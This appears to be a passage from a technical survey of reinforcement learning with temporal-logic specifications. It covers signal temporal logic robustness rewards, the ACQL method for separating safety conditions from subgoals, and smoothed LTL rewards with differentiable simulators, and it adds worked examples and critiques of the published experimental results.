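| CyclER | Follows the formula or the reward, depending on λ | Pursues the task reward and as much of one accepting path as it can complete |
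| ω-regular reward machine | Collects reward while keeping the formula satisfiable, then pursues only the formula | Maximises the discounted reward |
| Soft constraints, with planning | Puts the formula before the cost of the plan | Violates the formula as little as possible, then lowers the cost |

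## Signal temporal logic in Q-learning: from graded rewards to learned constraints

A robot that stops 10 centimetres short of its dock and a robot that never moves both violate F dock. If the reward depends only on whether a run satisfies the formula, both runs get the same reward. CyclER can add a reward for getting closer to the next region. Signal temporal logic (STL) goes further and gives every run a number that measures how well it satisfies the whole formula.

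STL formulas are built from inequalities on real-valued signals, such as "the distance to the wall is more than 1 metre", and their operators have time limits. G[0,4] means "at every time from 0 to 4", and F[0,4] means "at some time from 0 to 4".

### Robustness

The number is called robustness. As *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) puts it, a positive value implies that the run satisfies the formula, and the size of the value reflects how strongly the run satisfies or violates it. The rules are short:

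- the robustness of an inequality is the margin by which it holds, which is negative if it fails;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger;
- "always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

In a made-up example, a robot must always stay more than 1 metre from the wall and eventually get within 0.5 metres of the dock.

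| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the wall (m) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Margin for the wall | 1.0 | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Distance to the dock (m) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Margin for the dock | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | **0.2** |

The run has a robustness of 0.3 for the wall, 0.2 for the dock and 0.2 for both together. It would still satisfy the formula if every distance changed by less than 0.2 metres. The robustness for the dock would be −0.5 if the robot had stopped after step 3 and −3.5 if it had never moved.

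### Turning robustness into a reward

Q-learning can't use robustness directly because robustness is a minimum or maximum over a whole run rather than a sum of rewards, and it may depend on earlier states. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) handles both problems for formulas of the form F[0,T] φ and G[0,T] φ, where φ concerns only a short stretch of the run.

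The method first redefines the learner's state as the last τ states of the environment, where τ is the number of states needed to evaluate φ. For "enter the region within 20 steps and stay there for 3 steps", τ is 4. In one test, a grid of 16 cells with τ = 3 has 676 possible histories.

This kind of memory is practical only for short histories. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* gives the example of a simulated four-legged robot whose state is 37 numbers. A history of 1,024 steps would contain nearly 38,000 numbers, while the automaton for the paper's walking task has four states.

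The second change replaces the maximum with a sum of exponentials:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) · log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

The right-hand side is never less than the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β. For the dock margins in the table, the true maximum is 0.2, and the right-hand side is 0.77 with β = 1 and 0.2001 with β = 10. The same formula with the signs reversed approximates a minimum.

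Aksaray and colleagues then drop the logarithm, because a larger sum always has a larger logarithm, and are left with a sum of rewards. At each step, the agent receives e^(βr) for an "eventually" formula and −e^(−βr) for an "always" formula, where r is the robustness of φ over the last τ states. To maximise the probability of satisfaction instead, they replace r with 1 if the last τ states satisfy φ and 0 otherwise.

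According to their theorem, the resulting policy falls short of the best expected robustness, or the best satisfaction probability, by at most

log(T − τ + 2) / β

With T = 7, τ = 1 and β = 50, this is about 0.04. Discounting adds a small term that disappears as γ approaches 1.

Aksaray and colleagues remark that a large β, despite its appeal, raises the largest possible reward and so slows Q-learning. In their first test, a robot can end up 0.5 or 1.5 units inside its target region. With β = 50, the rewards are e²⁵ and e⁷⁵, and the second is about 5 × 10²¹ times the first. One chance visit to the deeper position can outweigh everything else in the Q-table.

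### Why the bound fails when outcomes are uncertain

The bound holds when each policy always produces the same run. If the outcomes are random, dropping the logarithm can change which policy is best, because a few extreme runs dominate an average of exponentials.

Suppose a robot must always stay more than 1 metre from the wall, and each of two routes comes near the wall at only one step. The first route always passes at 0.9 metres, so its robustness is −0.1. The second passes at 1.1 metres in 99% of runs and at 0.7 metres in the rest, so its average robustness is about 0.096. With β = 50, the expected reward at that step is about −148 on the first route and about −32,700 on the second. The learner therefore chooses the first route, even though it always violates the formula and the second satisfies it in 99% of runs. With β = 1, the learner would choose correctly at that step, so the larger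 β makes the policy worse here.

For "eventually", the same effect favours risky actions. If one action always takes the robot 0.5 metres inside the dock and another takes it 0.6 metres inside only 10% of the time, the second earns about 15 times as much reward on average.

The reward for satisfaction probability has a different flaw, which no value of β fixes. The agent receives it at every step where φ holds, although "eventually" requires φ to hold only once. A policy that reaches the dock half the time and stays for eight steps therefore receives about four times as much reward as one that is certain to reach it but stays for only one step. Hahn and colleagues' second counterexample showed the same problem with repeated rewards for accepting transitions.

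### Maximising robustness or satisfaction probability

Aksaray and colleagues compared the two objectives on small grids where the robot moved as intended 93% of the time. An earlier paper by the same group, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015), made a similar comparison without exponentials. Its algorithm updates the table backwards after each episode, using a maximum in place of the usual sum.

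| Test | What the learner maximised | Satisfaction rate | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016: reach a corner region within 7 steps | Probability | 0.999 | 0.523 |
| | Robustness | 1.000 | 1.497 |
| 2016: keep visiting two regions, each at least once in every 2 time units | Probability | 0.732 | 0.084 |
| | Robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |
| 2015: reach a blue region, then stay out of blue regions for a few steps | Probability | 1 | 0.229 |
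| | Robustness | 1 | 0.262 |
| 2015: keep visiting blue and green regions, each at least once in every 4 time units | Probability | 0 | −0.643 |
| | Robustness | 1 | 0.105 |

The difference is largest in the repeated tasks, where few runs satisfy the formula by chance. A robot that almost keeps the required rhythm gets a higher robustness reward than one that wanders, so the learner can improve step by step. With the probability reward, both get the same reward, and the learner has to search at random until a run succeeds.

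A policy that maximised the satisfaction probability could not have a lower one than the other policy. The rates of 0.732 and 0 therefore come from learning that had not converged, and Jones and colleagues point out that their guarantee requires infinitely many trials. In the 2016 tests, the step size in episode k was 0.95ᵏ. These step sizes add up to only 19, but the convergence proof for Q-learning requires an infinite sum. By episode 200 of 2,000, each update moved a Q-value less than 0.004% of the way to its new estimate. The comparison mostly shows what each learner had found in the first hundred or so episodes.

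Given enough training, robustness can be the worse objective. Suppose a robot can drive to either of two docks. It always reaches the narrow dock, with a margin of 0.1 metres. It reaches the wide dock 90% of the time, with a margin of 1 metre, and otherwise gets stuck 0.2 metres short. The average robustness is 0.1 for the narrow dock and 0.88 for the wide one, so the robot learns to accept a 10% risk of failure in exchange for a wider margin.

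Jones and colleagues offer a proof that maximising robustness also maximises the probability of satisfying an "eventually" formula, provided that states closer to satisfying it, or further inside the satisfying region, tend to have higher robustness. With the two docks, maximising robustness can give the wrong policy even when this condition holds. The proof varies the probability of success while holding the margins fixed, but switching docks changes both.

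Robustness does have an advantage when no policy can satisfy the formula, because a learner that maximises robustness still searches for the policy that comes closest to satisfying the formula on average.

### Separating safety conditions from subgoals

Another option is to use robustness only to judge safety and to leave progress to an automaton. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, do this with a method called ACQL. It translates the formula into a deterministic Büchi automaton and then reads two things off each automaton state q:

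1. **A safety condition.** The program finds the automaton states from which the run can no longer be accepted. Any label that would move the automaton from q into one of these states is forbidden while it is in q.
2. **A list of subgoals.** The program ignores the forbidden transitions and looks at the other ways out of q. The places mentioned there are the subgoals.

For the task "reach g₁ or g₂ without entering an unsafe region, and then reach g₃", the first automaton state has subgoals g₁ and g₂ and a safety condition to stay out of the unsafe region. The next state has g₃ as its only subgoal and no safety condition. The robot can therefore cross the region after reaching g₁ or g₂, which a fixed rule against entering it would forbid.

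The agent's state includes the automaton state and the current subgoals. Once the automaton has reached an accepting state, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends near the final goal.

### Choosing the best action among those judged safe

ACQL trains two neural networks. One estimates Qʳ, the usual discounted reward. The other estimates a safety value Qᶜ, the lowest robustness of the safety condition that the agent should expect from now on. The agent takes the action with the highest Qʳ among those with Qᶜ above 0. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the highest Qᶜ.

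Suppose driving through a hazard has a reward value of 0.9 and a safety value of −0.2, while driving around it has values of 0.7 and 0.3. The agent drives around it, despite the lower reward value. As in Kalweit and colleagues' method, the update for Qʳ also assumes that the agent will choose among safe actions later, but ACQL learns from violations to identify unsafe actions. ACQL doesn't protect the robot during training as a shield would, and 10% of the time the agent acts at random, whatever the two networks' values.

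The usual way to learn a constraint is to predict the discounted sum of future costs and keep it below a limit that the designer chooses. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and γ = 0.99, a violation 200 steps away adds only 0.13, so a limit of 0.2 would allow it. If the constraint uses the minimum instead, only its sign matters, so 0 can serve as the limit for every task.

If c is the current margin, the new estimate for the safety network is

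γᶜ · min(c, Qᶜ(s′, a′)) + (1 − γᶜ) · c

where a′ is the agent's next action and γᶜ is a separate discount factor for safety. With γᶜ = 1, the estimate would be the smaller of the current margin and the best guess about the future. In the experiments, γᶜ starts at 0.80 and rises to 0.98. Manganaris and colleagues found that they had to stop slightly below 1 for the network to learn accurately.

This cap limits how far ahead the agent can detect danger. Suppose the margin is 0.5 at every step until an unavoidable violation after n steps, when it drops to −0.5. The correct safety value is −0.5, but the formula gives 0.5 − 0.98ⁿ, which is positive from n = 35 on. The agent would treat the path as safe until the violation was 34 steps away.

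The test can also err when outcomes are random, because Qᶜ is an average. If an action leads to a lowest margin of 0.5 in 90% of runs and −0.5 in the rest, the average is 0.4. The action passes the test, although it violates the safety condition in 10% of runs.

### Learning from goals the agent did not aim for

The agent rarely earns the reward for finishing the task, so ACQL uses hindsight relabelling, an existing technique for agents that take a goal as input. After an episode, the program relabels the agent's final position as its subgoal and gives a reward of 1 for every step close to that position. If a robot heading for a shelf 8 metres away got only 5 metres, the episode becomes an example of how to travel 5 metres. During training, the program also moves the subgoals to random positions, which Manganaris and colleagues found necessary for stable learning.

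The tradeoff is that the reward network doesn't fully account for what comes after the current subgoals, which Manganaris and colleagues list as a limitation. If the robot can choose between g₁ and g₂, it may go to the nearer one even when the other is much closer to the next subgoal, g₃, like the hierarchical learner with two coffee machines.

### Fifteen simulated tasks

The tests used a point that moves in two dimensions, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". Each robot had five tasks:

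- **Sequence:** visit g₁ and then g₂.
- **Both:** visit g₁ and g₂ in any order.
- **Avoid:** reach g₁ and never enter an unsafe region.
- **Avoid until:** stay out of the region until reaching g₁, then go to g₂.
- **Loop:** visit g₁ and then g₂ again and again, and never enter the region.

One baseline, CRM, learns from counterfactual steps in a reward machine. It used shaped rewards and ended each episode at the first violation. The other, the Logical Options Framework (LOF), learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. ACQL and CRM trained for 5 million steps, while LOF trained for 5 million steps per subgoal.

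The table gives the percentage of test runs that satisfied the task, then the average number of steps spent near the final goal per 1,000-step episode. Each figure is an average over five training runs with 16 test episodes each. A test run with a safety violation counts as a failure, and Manganaris and colleagues report no separate violation rate.

| Robot and task | ACQL | LOF | CRM with shaping |
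|---|---|---|---|
| Point, sequence | 83.8 / 829.6 | 98.8 / 11.0 | 0.0 / 91.2 |
| Point, both | 98.8 / 841.1 | 100.0 / 470.7 | 61.3 / 420.6 |
| Point, avoid | 100.0 / 858.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 0.0 |
| Point, avoid until | 60.0 / 525.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 0.0 |
| Point, loop | 62.5 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Quadcopter, sequence | 100.0 / 813.5 | 98.8 / 32.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Quadcopter, both | 92.5 / 752.6 | 92.5 / 161.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
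| Quadcopter, avoid | 95.0 / 822.7 | 15.0 / 3.5 | 2.5 / 4.1 |
| Quadcopter, avoid until | 97.5 / 726.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Quadcopter, loop | 82.5 / 2.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Ant, sequence | 98.8 / 555.8 | 91.2 / 53.2 | 1.2 / 5.5 |
| Ant, both | 98.8 / 587.2 | 76.2 / 158.0 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Ant, avoid | 85.0 / 683.7 | 8.8 / 38.3 | 3.8 / 0.0 |
| Ant, avoid until | 87.5 / 193.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
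| Ant, loop | 77.5 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

On tasks without an unsafe region, ACQL succeeded in 95% of runs on average and LOF in 93%. LOF, which learns to reach goals but not to stay at them, spent far fewer steps near the final goal. On tasks with an unsafe region, excluding the loop tasks, the average success rate was 87.5% for ACQL, 4% for LOF and 2% for CRM.

Manganaris and colleagues conclude that penalizing an agent and ending episodes early don't reliably keep it out of unsafe regions. The success rates alone can't establish this, because an agent also fails if it avoids the unsafe region but never reaches the goal. A penalty of 1,000 per step could have that effect, as it did for the delivery robot that stayed at its start. CRM's result on the point's sequence task is also puzzling, because its agent spent 91 steps near the final goal, which should require finishing the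 task, yet its success rate was 0.

ACQL's results vary between training runs. On the point's "avoid until" task, the success rate over five runs averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 54.8, which is possible only if three runs always succeeded and two never did. The loop results are weaker evidence than the others because a run counted as a success if it completed one safe loop, while the formula requires infinitely many.

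The tasks have continuous positions and speeds but only a few actions, because the agent has to compare every action's value. Each action moves the robot in one of four or six directions. For the ant, each action runs a walking policy that Manganaris and colleagues trained beforehand for 50 million steps. The unsafe regions are only labels, so the robots can pass through them without crashing.

### What happens without relabelling or the minimum

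In two further experiments, Manganaris and colleagues removed one part of ACQL at a time. Neither included the loop tasks.

| Version | Tasks | Success rate | Steps near the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | All others | 91.5% | 682.5 |
| No hindsight relabelling | All others | 12.9% | 95.7 |
| Complete method | With an unsafe region | 75.4% | 545.8 |
| Summed costs instead of the minimum | With an unsafe region | 4.6% | 8.0 |

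For the summed costs, they tried limits of 0, 10, 40 and 60 and used the best. The complete method's 75.4% doesn't match the main results, which average 87.5% on the same kinds of task, but this discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between 75.4% and 4.6%.

### A robot arm in a cabinet

Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints. The tip of the arm had to visit three places in a storage cabinet in order, without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials and averaged 908 steps near the final goal. They then ran it successfully on the real arm, but they don't report the number of real trials or the success rate.

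Sixteen successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. The real-world test was also fairly easy, because the simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly and the policy chose its actions from the simulation's state. Manganaris and colleagues call it a first step and leave imperfect models and limited sensing for later work.

### Which formulas and which guarantee

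ACQL covers formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express. These include all the tasks in the table, but not F G a.

Manganaris and colleagues prove that their learning rule converges when there are finitely many states and actions and the learner updates every table entry infinitely often. The safety values must change fastest, the reward values more slowly, and the safety discount γᶜ slowest of all as it approaches 1. They conclude that the final policy earns the most reward and, if possible, never violates the safety condition.

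The second part of this conclusion holds only when outcomes are certain, because the average margin can be positive even with occasional violations. The reward also has an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, so the agent can still prefer an early chance of reward to a certain reward later. The proof doesn't apply to the experiments, which used neural networks and kept γᶜ at or below 0.98. For the simulated robots and the arm, the evidence of correctness is the success rate in test runs.

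Other researchers have tried to combine STL with automata more directly, as in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

### Differentiating through a simulator

Relabelling gives the agent more frequent rewards, but the agent still has to discover by trial and error which actions produce them. A differentiable simulator can calculate how a small change in an action would change the later states and the reward. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* applies this to LTL.

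Its parking example shows why ordinary LTL rewards make this difficult. A car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at a constant rate a, in metres per second squared, and stops after 50/a metres. It may park between 10 and 20 metres from the start or between 30 and 40, but it must not touch the grass in between. The formula is F G park ∧ G ¬grass, which the car satisfies when a is between 2.5 and 5. The satisfaction probability is 1 in this range and 0 outside it, so a car with a = 1 gets almost no indication that it should brake harder.

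The method smooths the labels. If a proposition has the form g(s) > 0, the program treats it as true with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g(s)))

If distances are measured in centimetres, a robot 3 centimetres inside the dock counts as "at the dock" with probability 0.95, and one 3 centimetres outside with probability 0.05. The program keeps a probability for each automaton state, and the reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. The rewards and discounts otherwise follow Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors. Every step of the calculation is smooth, so the program can differentiate the reward with respect to the robot's actions. Because the method uses limit-deterministic automata, it also covers formulas such as F G park.

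Smooth labels can give credit for events that never happened. If a robot waits 3 centimetres outside the dock, its probability of having arrived rises a little at each step, and after 50 steps the automaton gives the "done" state a probability of 0.91. The paper gives a bound on the difference between smooth and ordinary returns, but waiting there forever violates it. With one proposition and a discount factor of 0.99 in accepting states, the bound is about 0.83, while the smooth return approaches 1 and the ordinary return is 0. The paper notes that a correct objective requires label probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 beyond some distance from the threshold. A steeper curve comes closer to this, but it makes the derivatives too small to be useful far from the threshold and very large near it.

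### The measured speed gain

The experiments used a cart-pole system and three robots with legs. Each of these robots had to keep its body above a critical height, repeatedly rise above a safer height, and accelerate to a target speed and then stop. Two of the four algorithms used derivatives from the simulator, but only through short segments of a run, because derivatives over long runs tend to explode or vanish. The other two, PPO and SAC, are standard algorithms that learn only from sampled rewards. The table shows the results over five training runs of 100 million steps. The returns are estimates of the satisfaction probability.

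| Robot | With simulator derivatives | PPO and SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | Above 0.8 within 20 million steps | All SAC runs and one PPO run learned nothing useful |
| Hopper (one leg) | Above 0.8 within 20 million steps | PPO needed all 100 million steps, and one SAC run got stuck |
| Cheetah (two legs) | Above 0.9 | PPO settled on a worse policy, and SAC got stuck |
| Ant (four legs) | Quickly reached near-optimal policies | Settled on worse policies |

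On the hopper, learning was therefore about five times as fast as with PPO. Across the experiments, final returns were up to twice as high.

Both the smooth rewards and the algorithms that differentiate them contributed to this gain. PPO and SAC did no better with smooth rewards than with ordinary ones. With ordinary rewards, the derivative-based algorithms did much worse than with smooth ones, and mostly worse than PPO and SAC. All four algorithms learned the task when the formula specified only one simple goal, so the advantage appears when the formula is hard to satisfy by chance.

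The paper also made reward machines smooth and tested them on the two HalfCheetah tasks from the work on CRM and HRM. On the back-and-forth task, the new method reached a return of about 12,200 after 1 million steps, compared with about 8,300 for CRM after 3 million. On the task with markers in a row, it reached about 10,900 after 500,000 steps, compared with about 9,100 for HRM with shaping after 3 million. The CRM and HRM figures come from curves in the earlier paper, not from new runs in the same simulator, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

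All of this requires a differentiable simulator and propositions that depend smoothly on its state, such as on a distance or a battery level, rather than on a category such as parcel type. Collisions can also produce very large derivatives that disrupt learning, which is one reason for cutting runs into short segments.
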